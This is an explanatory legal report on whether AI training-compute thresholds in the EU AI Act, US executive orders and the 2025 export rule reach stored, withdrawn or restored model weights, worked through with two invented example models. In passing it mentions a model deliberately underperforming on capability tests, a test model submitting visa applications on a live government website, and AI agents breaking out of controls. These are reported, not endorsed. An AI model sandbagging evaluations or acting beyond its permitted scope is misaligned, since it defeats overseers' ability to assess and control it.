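# Whether Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation Apply to Stored and Restored Model Weights

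## Stored model weights and the ways a compute threshold can apply to them

A training-compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on how much computation was used to train an AI model. A duty, a presumption of risk or a ban applies only to models above the cut-off. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI developers sets its threshold at 10^26.

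Compute-threshold rules are usually written for companies that train a new model and then release it. But a trained model is a file, so its owner can also take it off the market, store it for years at almost no cost, and run it again without further training. Or the owner can store an unreleased model, train it further, and release the result. Whether a threshold rule applies to the model at each of these points depends on the rule's wording.

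### Weights, training compute and two example models

The file holds the model's weights, or parameters. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a model as a large set of numbers in a certain arrangement, which training adjusts as the model processes data. For a language model, the data is text split into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, many trillions of times over. When training stops, the weights stop changing. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model.

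Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total rather than a speed, and the Institute for Law & AI's article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip can do 3.12×10^14 operations a second, so it can do about 1.9×10^20 in a week.

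For language models there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as many, or 4. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N should include only those parameters.

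Two example models run through all the cases that follow. Both are invented, and both use all their parameters on every token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 10^12 | 5×10^11 |
| Training tokens (D) | 1.7×10^13 | 2×10^13 |
| Compute of the first run | 1.02×10^26 FLOP | 6×10^25 FLOP |
| End of the first run | December 2024 | 2025 |
| Afterwards | On the market from January 2025, withdrawn in December 2025, restored unchanged in March 2027 | In storage, unreleased; then a further 5×10^25 FLOP of training and a first release in 2027 |

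Model A's training compute is just above the 10^26 threshold. Model B's first round of training is well below the threshold, and the model exceeds it only if one adds the second round, for a total of 1.1×10^26.

### What it costs to train, keep and restore Model A

Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million. They assumed a rent of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they called rather optimistic. Their figures imply about 39 million chip-hours, or just under 40 million for Model A. Rents are now higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 in an index of transactions for mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. At those prices, training Model A would cost about $109 million or $140 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that buyers took up new capacity months before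 it came online, although most of the market had expected H100 rents to drop considerably as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

These are low estimates. Forty million chip-hours is enough only if the chips run at roughly 70 percent of their rated speed. At 40 percent, which is probably closer to what large runs achieve, Model A needs about 72 million chip-hours. That is five months on 20,000 chips, and $196 million at the transaction price. Staff and earlier experiments would cost extra.

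Model A's weights are 10^12 numbers. At 2 bytes each, a common format, they fill 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The cheapest cloud archive storage has in recent years cost around a tenth of a cent per gigabyte per month. At that rate, storing Model A costs $2 a month, or $24 a year. At ten times that rate, it would cost $240 a year. Copying the file takes 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. Some cloud companies also charge for moving data out. Keenable (2026), a compilation of chip-rental offers, lists a charge of about $0.087 per gigabyte for Microsoft's Azure, so moving one copy of Model A out would cost about $174.

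To restore the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of a group of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so Model A needs at least 25 of them, and four standard servers of eight chips each leave some memory to spare. Those 32 chips rent for about $88 an hour at the transaction price. They run one copy of the model, and a service for millions of users would need many more. Old software can add to the cost. A commenter on the post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* thought that running a retired model once a month would take negligible compute, but that costs would rise if the programs it depends on were hard to install.

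Restoring a model adds no training compute. The formula counts the tokens used in training, and restoration involves none, so Model A comes out of storage in March 2027 with the same 1.02×10^26 FLOP it had in December 2024. Running the model uses inference compute, which does not count toward a training-compute threshold. Inference takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and for a widely used model the total can far exceed training compute, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. Model A would match its training total after processing about 5×10^13 tokens.

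### What developers do with retired models

Developers retire models because serving them is expensive, but storing their weights is cheap. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published by Claude developer Anthropic, states that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with the number offered. In it, Anthropic commits to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a low-cost step. The commitment also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on. It might not cover a model like Model B, which is unreleased and perhaps unused.

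In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page still included the commitment, along with the company's hope to make past models publicly available again at some point. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 both left service in the summer of 2026, so under that commitment their weights are now in storage. A retired model can still be in use, however. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, continued to offer it to all paying users of its chat service and to developers on request.

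OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case of a model being withdrawn and then restored. OpenAI dropped it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers after strong protests from users. A day is far too short for a training run of any size, so the model OpenAI brought back was the existing one.

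The second retirement has been slower. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, by which time only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it on a given day. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still use it through the API, the interface that lets their software call OpenAI's models. The oldest API version was due to end on 23 October, and OpenAI lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for the two dated versions that remain. OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so some use may continue even then. For most of 2026, then, GPT-4o was withdrawn from some products and available in others. A rule that depends on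 withdrawal would have to specify which products a model must be withdrawn from. The hypothetical Model A is a simpler case because it disappears from every product at once.

Some users now want OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), describes a proposal of 7 October that OpenAI publish them under a suitable licence. The proposal excludes training data, training methods and internal tools, on the grounds that the trained model is enough. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with sufficient hardware could restore GPT-4o, and OpenAI could no longer withdraw it.

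A model can also go out of service while it is still new. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, took them offline, and was to restore access on 1 July after the US government allowed it (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*).

### Why regulators count training compute

The case for compute thresholds rests on a correlation between training compute and potential for harm. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these links is loose and call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still think it is the most suitable measure currently available for identifying general-purpose models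 that deserve regulators' attention.

Their other reasons are practical. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data, so a regulator can require precautions during the run. Training compute is a single number and easy to calculate. Companies that rent out chips can help to check it without seeing the model or its data. Cheating is hard, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities.

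*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives much the same list and concludes that a threshold should serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some means of updating it. Heim and Koessler discuss a 2024 paper by Hooker, who doubted that compute tracks risk and expected thresholds to go out of date quickly. They reply that this matters less if a threshold is used only to select models for closer scrutiny, and the developer's obligations then depend on capability tests.

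Training compute is a reasonable first filter for new models. The argument for it is weaker for stored models, because training compute describes a model's history, not its present use, and knowing the figure early matters little once the model exists. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as a first filter partly because nobody can run them before development, but that objection doesn't apply to a stored model. Their other objections still hold: it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, results shift with small changes in the questions, and a developer or a model might underperform on purpose. Compute also has one remaining advantage for stored models, since the developer already has the number.

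The capability that a given amount of training compute can produce also changes over time. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms for language models are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. Twenty-seven months, or three doublings, pass between the end of Model A's training and its return in March 2027. If the trend held, a developer could by then train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute, about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, and a 10^26 rule that covers Model A would not apply to the new model.

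However, developers can improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements, including fine-tuning and better prompting, can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning usually uses around 1 percent of the original run's compute. A stored model could therefore be much more capable after it is restored and improved, with almost no change in its official compute figure.

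There is also no agreed standard for what to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large training run, known as pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws are about pre-training, that later training is small by comparison (up to about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that remeasuring after every round of fine-tuning would be burdensome. The AI Act uses a cumulative count that includes later training. The choice between these methods determines the result for Model B but does not affect Model A. The argument that later training is small does not apply to Model B, because its second round of training is 83 percent as large as its first.

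### Thresholds that count parameters instead

A rule can also be based on the size of a model. Annex XIII of the AI Act, for instance, lists the number of parameters among the criteria for identifying a model with systemic risk. Parameters are easy to count, and Heim and Koessler agree that their number tracks capability to some extent. They prefer compute because a mixture-of-experts design can add many parameters without making the model much more capable, and a developer can remove parameters after training (pruning) without necessarily making it less capable.

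With stored models another difference matters more. Anyone who holds the file can count its parameters, but the file does not show the training compute. Suppose an inspector finds a copy of Model A on a server. The inspector can see 10^12 parameters. To apply the formula the inspector also needs D, and the weights do not record it. A model of the same size trained on a tenth of the text would have used 1.02×10^25 FLOP, and its file would be exactly as large. (The size in bytes is a poor guide even to the parameters: storing each number in half a byte shrinks Model A to 500 gigabytes, with all 10^12 parameters still there.)

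A size threshold can apply to a file of unknown origin, but a compute threshold depends on evidence from outside the file, such as the developer's records, a cloud company's logs or a published estimate. This evidence is usually available for a recent model from a large company. It could be hard to find for an old model whose developer has closed or sold its assets, or for a copy that has passed between several people or organizations.

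### Four things a rule can attach to

The number in a threshold settles which models are large enough to matter. It leaves open what has to happen before the rule binds anyone. In the laws and proposals on this subject, a rule attaches to one of four things, or to some combination of them:

- If it attaches to the act of training, a stored model stays outside it for as long as nobody trains the model further.
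- If it attaches to the weights, a stored model is inside it the whole time, and whoever holds or transfers the file may have duties.
- If it attaches to release or use, a stored model is outside it until someone restores the model, and the rule must then make clear whether a second release counts.
- If it attaches to the developer, a stored model can be the reason a company has duties at all, even if the company never runs it again.

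Whether and when a threshold applies to a stored model depends on what the rule regulates. Suppose a rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes effect on 1 January 2026, the month after Model A went into storage. If the rule regulates training, it does not apply to Model A, whose training ended in 2024. If it regulates weights, it applies on the first day, even though nobody is using the file. If it regulates release, it does not apply until Model A is released again in March 2027. It may not apply even then if it covers only a model's first release, which for Model A was in January 2025. If it regulates developers, the result may depend on verb tense. A rule for any company that "has trained" a model above the threshold covers Model A's developer at once, but it may not if the wording is "trains".

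Model B is below the threshold throughout 2026, so none of the four versions applies to it while it is in storage. If the rule counts compute cumulatively, further training brings Model B's total to 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and any of the four could apply from that point. If the rule counts only the first training run, the total stays at 6×10^25 FLOP, and none of them applies to the model's release in 2027.

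## The 2023 US executive order: reporting who holds the weights

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was the first US federal rule to use a training-compute threshold, and it covered stored weights as well as training runs. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. The order applied to AI companies only indirectly, through section 4.2(a), which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from them under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence.

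Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning potential "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models with dangerous uses. Boak's (2024) headline, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, mentions the safety tests, but the order's reporting duties also covered the weights.

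### What section 4.2(a) required

The duties fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. They were to report "on an ongoing basis" on these subjects:

- **Training:** any current or planned work on training, developing or producing such models, and the security of the training process.
- **Weights:** who owns and who possesses the weights of any such model, and how the company protects them from theft and hacking.
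- **Tests:** how any finished model performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to find flaws and dangerous behaviour.

The weights duty covers a stored model, although the training duty does not. The wording of the weights duty does not mention release or use, and a company owns and possesses the weights of a withdrawn or unreleased model just as it does those of a model on sale. Security measures may even matter more for a model in storage, since a thief needs only the file. Older models are also covered, because the order's threshold applies to any model that "was trained" with enough compute and has no starting date.

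The owner of a model's weights may not be the one who possesses them. If Model A's developer stores the weights with a cloud company, the developer owns them and the cloud company possesses them, at least physically, so a full report would presumably name both.

The main limit on the reporting requirement was in its opening words, which covered only companies that were developing a model or intended to. A company that had stopped development and kept its old weights had a good argument that the order did not apply to it. The counterargument is that "developing" describes a line of business, or that keeping weights for later improvement shows an intent to develop.

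The narrow reading looks stronger because of how the order treats computing clusters, the large groups of linked chips used for training. Section 4.2(a)(ii) applies to companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, so possessing one was enough. The drafters could have made possession of weights sufficient too, but they did not.

### Testing a stored file against the order

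The order directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model adds several other conditions, only some of which can be checked from a stored file.

| Condition | What an inspector needs to check it |
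|---|---|
| At least tens of billions of parameters | The file |
| More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer's or cloud company's records |
| More than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequences | Records for the compute; the list of tokens usually kept with the weights may show the type of data |
| Training on broad data, generally with self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels) | Records, although the answer is obvious for an ordinary language model |
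| Usefulness across a wide range of contexts | A working copy of the model |
| High performance at seriously dangerous tasks, or easy modification to reach it | A working copy, and perhaps some fine-tuning |

The dangerous tasks include helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and finding software flaws for powerful cyberattacks. A model still meets the definition if the product has built-in safeguards. An inspector could restore Model A privately and test it for these abilities. Renting 32 chips for a week of tests would cost just under $15,000 at the price given earlier, but the tests would not reveal the model's training compute.

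The parameter condition excludes few large models. If "tens of billions" means at least 20 billion, Model A has fifty times the minimum and Model B has twenty-five times. During its first period of storage, Model B has enough parameters, but its training compute of 6×10^25 FLOP is below the interim threshold.

The order also leaves unclear whether developers must report a model that exceeds a threshold but falls outside the definition of a dual-use foundation model. By the standard formula, a biology model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of DNA and protein sequences has a training compute of 1.05×10^23 operations, just over the biological threshold. But it has too few parameters to meet the definition, and it would be hard to call it useful across a wide range of contexts. The thresholds apply to "any model" above them, which suggests that its developer should report,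 but the reporting duties themselves concern dual-use foundation models.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, set out in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds at the time. Either of two "applicable activities" would start a report:

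- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and sufficiently fast connections between its machines.

A company or any other US person would have to notify the bureau if it was doing either of these or planned to within six months. Notifications would be due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The April notification, for example, would include everything planned until 15 October.

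The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2(a): training, the ownership, possession and protection of weights, and red-team results. The bureau could also ask about other matters of safety or national security. It left the 10^23 threshold for biological models to a separate survey.

So the government would still learn about stored weights, but only from a company that had first reported a training run or a cluster. Because the questions covered "any" dual-use foundation models, a developer that kept Model A in storage while training a successor above 10^26 operations would also have to answer them for Model A's weights.

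The proposal also changed what the threshold measured. The order covered a model that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, which most naturally means the total used to train it. The proposed rule counted the operations in a training run. It defined training to include fine-tuning, so a large enough fine-tuning run on an old model could trigger a report, but it did not provide for adding separate runs together.

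Model B's two rounds of training use 6×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP, so neither would trigger a report under the proposal, but their total of 1.1×10^26 exceeds the order's threshold. The bureau might have argued that both rounds were one run, since it defined a training run as "any process" by which a model learns from data. That argument would be convincing if the developer had paused for a weekend, but much less so if the model had spent a long period in storage between rounds.

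### A company that only keeps an old model

Suppose a company holds Model A's weights, plans no large training run or cluster, and has never had to notify the bureau. The proposed rule would not require it to report anything, however long it kept the weights.

A company that had already notified would have to confirm, for seven consecutive quarters after its last applicable activity, that it had nothing more to report. If the proposed rule had been in force throughout Model A's training, and the developer had then done nothing else reportable, the last confirmation would have been due on 15 October 2026. The model returns to the market five months later. Restoring it involves no training run, so its return would not require a new report.

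But if the company acquired a large enough cluster, even just to serve customers, it would have to notify the bureau and then answer questions about the stored weights. The threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, about 3,000 times the 32 needed to run one copy of Model A.

The explanation published with the proposal is broader than the proposed regulation. In the Federal Register notice, the bureau wrote that companies that "have developed" dual-use foundation models would have to submit information quarterly. It also described the seven confirmations as statements that nothing in the last report had changed. Under that explanation, a company that sold or moved its weights would have to report the change, whereas under the regulation's text it would only confirm that it had no applicable activities. The regulation would normally prevail where the two conflict, but a company relying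 on the narrower version would have wanted the final rule to resolve the conflict.

*U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements On The Development, Acquisition Or Possession* (2024), from the law firm Baker Botts, took the broader view that both developers and owners of powerful models would have to report. That is close to the text for clusters, but owning a model was not itself a reason to notify. The regulation provided for questions about a model's ownership only after a notification.

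The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated purposes help explain this choice. It wanted to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the necessary hardware. An old file adds little to that information about industrial capacity. But the bureau also said in its announcement that the information would help ensure that the technology could withstand cyberattacks and had limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. A stored copy of Model A matters for both. The Defense Production Act, as quoted in the proposal, allowed the government to require reports from "any person", so the bureau probably could have included people who only held weights.

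### Model A and the buyer who never trained

Model A's training ended while the order was in force, and its developer was the kind of company the order covered, but Commerce might never have received a report on the finished weights. The survey went out in January 2024, eleven months before training ended, so it could have covered Model A only as a current or planned project. The quarterly system that would have collected updates was still a proposal when training ended.

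Now suppose that another US firm buys a copy of Model A's weights in 2026, and that the order and the proposed rule are both still in place. The firm has never trained a model and doesn't intend to. It can run Model A as well as the developer can, but neither text requires it to report:

- Under the order, the firm is not developing a model or showing an intent to develop one. Owning and possessing the weights does not bring it in.
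- Under the proposed rule, buying weights is not an applicable activity, and the firm needs far too few chips to reach the cluster threshold.

The government might still learn of the sale from the seller, the model's original developer. If the seller was still developing large models, the order required it to report on the ownership and possession of the weights of "any" dual-use foundation models, which could reasonably include a copy it had sold. If the seller had stopped developing them, nobody would have a clear duty to report where either copy was.

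The form of the purchase could also matter. The proposed rule's definition of a company included its legal successor, so a firm that took over the whole developer might have to submit the developer's remaining quarterly confirmations, while a firm that bought only the weights file probably would not.

The order and the proposed rule would also treat fine-tuning differently. Suppose the buyer fine-tunes Model A with 1 percent of its original compute, or about 10^24 FLOP. The buyer is arguably developing a model, and the model's total compute is above 10^26 FLOP, so the order's duties could apply, including the duty to report who holds the weights. The proposed rule would not require a report for this run, because the run is only about a hundredth of the threshold size.

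### Federal reporting duties since the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order. The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal when the AGORA policy database collected its copy, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), in November 2024. A proposed rule is not binding, so it makes little practical difference whether Commerce has formally withdrawn it. Commerce dealt with transfers of weights separately, in a January 2025 export rule.

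Federal policy in 2026 has concentrated on new models and on incidents. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary review in which developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new system before wider release. According to the Congressional Research Service, classified tests of cyber capabilities determine which models are covered. The administration had not published the resulting framework by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the unknowns. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an old model returned to service would count as a new system.

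In late September the White House added another executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke of preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

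The nearest thing to a federal reporting duty came in October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications on a live government website. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told companies to report and immediately remedy rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. However, its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Stan reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting a few days later, but assigned an official to build a reporting system. Guidance that three federal agencies published the next day is voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building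 Block of AI Governance*).

A House bill introduced on 25 June would require AI developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reported on 30 November that federal law still did not clearly require companies to report cases of AI agents breaking out of their controls, and that US reporting duties came largely from the states.

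None of these measures requires anyone to report that they hold model weights. Model A's developer therefore has no known federal duty to report that the model is in storage, and the buyer has none to report its copy. The October directive might apply if someone stole the file, because the planned reporting system is meant to include breaches and hacks, but otherwise a model that nobody is running has no behaviour to report.

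## The 2025 US export rule: licensing the transfer of weights

The 2023 executive order asked some companies to report who held their weights, but it did not restrict where they could send them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did so in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send the weights of the largest models abroad. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply.

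Most of the rule was about advanced chips. The part about weights was a new entry, 4E091, in the Commerce Control List, the government's list of goods, software and technology subject to export controls.

### What needed a licence

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model "trained utilizing 10^26 or more" operations, and it defined parameters as any values learned during training, so the controlled item was the file containing the weights. The entry set no earliest training date and did not exempt older models. Model A, which finished training in December 2024 at 1.02×10^26 FLOP, was therefore a controlled item from the rule's first day. Withdrawing the model from the market in December 2025 did not change its status.

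Owning a controlled item did not require a licence. Moving it did, in any of three ways:

- **Export:** sending the weights out of the United States.
- **Re-export:** sending them from one foreign country to another.
- **Transfer within a country:** passing them to a new user, or putting them to a new use, inside the same foreign country.

A developer could therefore store Model A in the United States indefinitely without a licence. Sending a copy to a foreign archive was an export, even if nobody there ever ran the model. Keeping the copy there after it had arrived lawfully did not itself require a licence. A developer that put a copy in Brazil before the compliance date could leave it there, but moving it to Chile or giving it to a new user would trigger the licence requirement.

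Storage itself mattered in two situations. General Prohibition Ten, an older part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to store or use an item knowing that someone exported it illegally. The rule also required that "validated end users", data-centre operators that the bureau approves in advance to receive chips, "only store or transfer" controlled weights at facilities in certain countries or under certain owners.

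The rule did not restrict access through an API. If the developer restored Model A on servers in the United States and sold access to customers in Brazil, the weights would not leave the country, so the developer would not need a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security controlled model weights because the file is easy to store, copy and send. The bureau reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained one copy could have the model's full capabilities permanently, and that further copies would be hard to stop. It exempted smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

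### Where Model A could go

Whether a company could receive weights depended mainly on where it had its headquarters. The rule listed the United States and 18 foreign countries and territories, including Japan, Norway, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in these places could usually receive weights without a licence application, under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. Applications for all other recipients faced a presumption of denial, meaning that the bureau would normally refuse them. The exception was never available for Macau or for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

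For a copy of Model A leaving the United States, the results would be as follows.

| Location of the archive | Headquarters of the company receiving the copy | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | United States or Norway | No licence, if the archive meets the security conditions |
| Norway | Brazil | Licence needed, probably refused |
| Brazil | United States | No licence, if the archive meets the security conditions |
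| Brazil | Brazil | Licence needed, probably refused |
| China | Any country | Licence needed, probably refused |

The rule was less clear for a developer that rented storage from a Brazilian company. The developer would still own the weights, but the file would be on the Brazilian company's machines. The exception covered exports to "entities obtaining the items", which could mean either the developer or the storage company, so a cautious developer would have asked the bureau before sending the file.

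### Security conditions for an archive abroad

The security conditions would have made foreign storage much more expensive than the $24 a year estimated earlier for a basic cloud archive. The bureau wrote them for data centres full of chips, but the exception applied them to any facility storing controlled weights. The conditions were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule.

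The facility had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Staff with unescorted access needed vetting, and the operator had to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

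Other conditions required the weights to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data, which would rule out ordinary shared cloud storage. The operator also had to limit the speed of outgoing data on every connection that gave access to the weights. If the limit was high enough to allow the whole weights file to be extracted within six months, the connection could offer only a narrow, well-defined API.

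Model A's file is 2 terabytes, so the six-month limit caps the transfer rate at about 127 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1 megabit a second. An ordinary office connection is faster than that, and a 10-gigabit connection is about 10,000 times faster. An archive could meet this limit by keeping the file offline, but it would still need the guards, the vetting and the annual assessment.

### Counting operations, including those of other models

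The bureau's technical notes used the standard formula, 6 × N × D. The count was cumulative and covered pre-training and "any subsequent training", including fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. It made no allowance for a gap between rounds of training.

Model B was therefore not a controlled item during its first period in storage, when its total was 6×10^25 FLOP. Entry 4E091 would not have stopped its developer from sending the file to an archive in any country, although older sanctions and limits on particular recipients might have. Its second round of training adds 5×10^25 FLOP, and the total reaches 10^26 when that round is 80 percent complete. Every version saved from then on would be a controlled item, but a copy of the original 6×10^25 FLOP file would not.

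The notes also covered synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. Distillation uses such data and can produce a capable model with little training compute of its own. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations spent training that model too.

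Suppose a company trains a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which Model A generated 2 trillion:

| What the rule counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2×10^24 |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens with Model A | 4×10^24 |
| Training Model A | 1.02×10^26 |
| Total | 1.07×10^26 |

The small model is over the threshold, although its own training used about 1 percent of that amount. If Model A had generated only 5 percent of the tokens, the count would have been 1.2×10^24. Withdrawing Model A later would not reduce the count, because it depends on how the developers trained the two models.

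The rule limited this chain of counting. It counted no operation twice, and if several unpublished models had supplied the data, it counted only the one with the most training compute. It also treated different versions of one model as a single model, so a developer could not avoid the 10 percent test by spreading the work over several saved versions.

The main practical problem is that a small model's file does not show which model generated its training data, and an exporter who bought the file from someone else might have no way to find out.

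### Published weights

The rule had two exclusions. The first was for published weights, which anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The bureau knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks "for now".

Model A's developer would probably have been refused a licence to send one copy to a Brazilian company, but the exclusion would have let it publish the weights to the whole world without applying for one. The rule stated that its conditions for data centres did not prevent intentional publication.

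A model developed further from published weights was also exempt from control if the extra training did not exceed 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The bureau's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2×10^25, but the regulation has 2.5×10^25.) Even if Model B's developer had published the first version, the second round of 5×10^25 operations would have been twice the limit. The finished model, at 1.1×10^26, would have been controlled unless the developer published it too.

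### How a stored model could leave control

The second exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open one. The bureau argued that nobody would bother to steal such a model when a stronger one was free to download.

The regulation put this in terms of compute. Let M be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, judged by a set of widely used benchmarks. Entry 4E091 did not control a closed model trained with fewer than M operations. For unpublished weights, the threshold was in effect:

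the higher of 10^26 and M

Suppose M is 8×10^25 when Model A goes into storage. Model A is above both figures, so it is controlled. Some months later, another company publishes a much better model, and M rises to 1.5×10^26. Model A is now below M, so it is no longer controlled, even though the file has not changed. Its developer could send it to the Brazilian archive without a licence under 4E091. The finished version of Model B, at 1.1×10^26, would no longer be controlled for the same reason.

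How soon this would happen depends on how one calculates M, and the regulation is hard to interpret on this point. It based M on "the most efficient" published training methods, so M falls as those methods improve. On the estimate used earlier, matching Model A in March 2027 would take only about 1.3×10^25 operations. An open model could then be clearly better than Model A and still have an M of only 5×10^25. Model A, trained with 10^26 operations using older methods, would remain controlled even though it is the weaker model.

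The regulation added that M "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This could mean only that M never falls once calculated, which would stop a model from coming back under control but would not help Model A. It could also mean that the calculation should ignore improvements in training methods, in which case Model A would leave control about when an open model overtook it. The second reading fits the bureau's stated purpose better, because the bureau described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", and an old model in storage is the most likely example.

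An exporter could settle this by relying on guidance from the bureau, or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had published one. It could also ask the bureau to classify the model.

### Weights made outside the United States

The rule also applied to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained them on advanced chips subject to US export controls. Under this "foreign direct product" rule, a French company that trained Model A on Nvidia chips in France could keep the weights there without a license, but would need one from the US government to send them to a company in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model on other chips or compressing it would not remove the control.

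This closed a gap. Model B's developer could have sent the uncontrolled 6×10^25 file to a data centre in Brazil and done the second round of training there, so that the finished weights never left the United States. But if the chips were subject to US controls, the weights would be too. A validated end user would have needed the bureau's approval to run that second round in Brazil, because its conditions barred it from even partly training a model above the threshold outside the listed countries.

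### Non-enforcement and repeal

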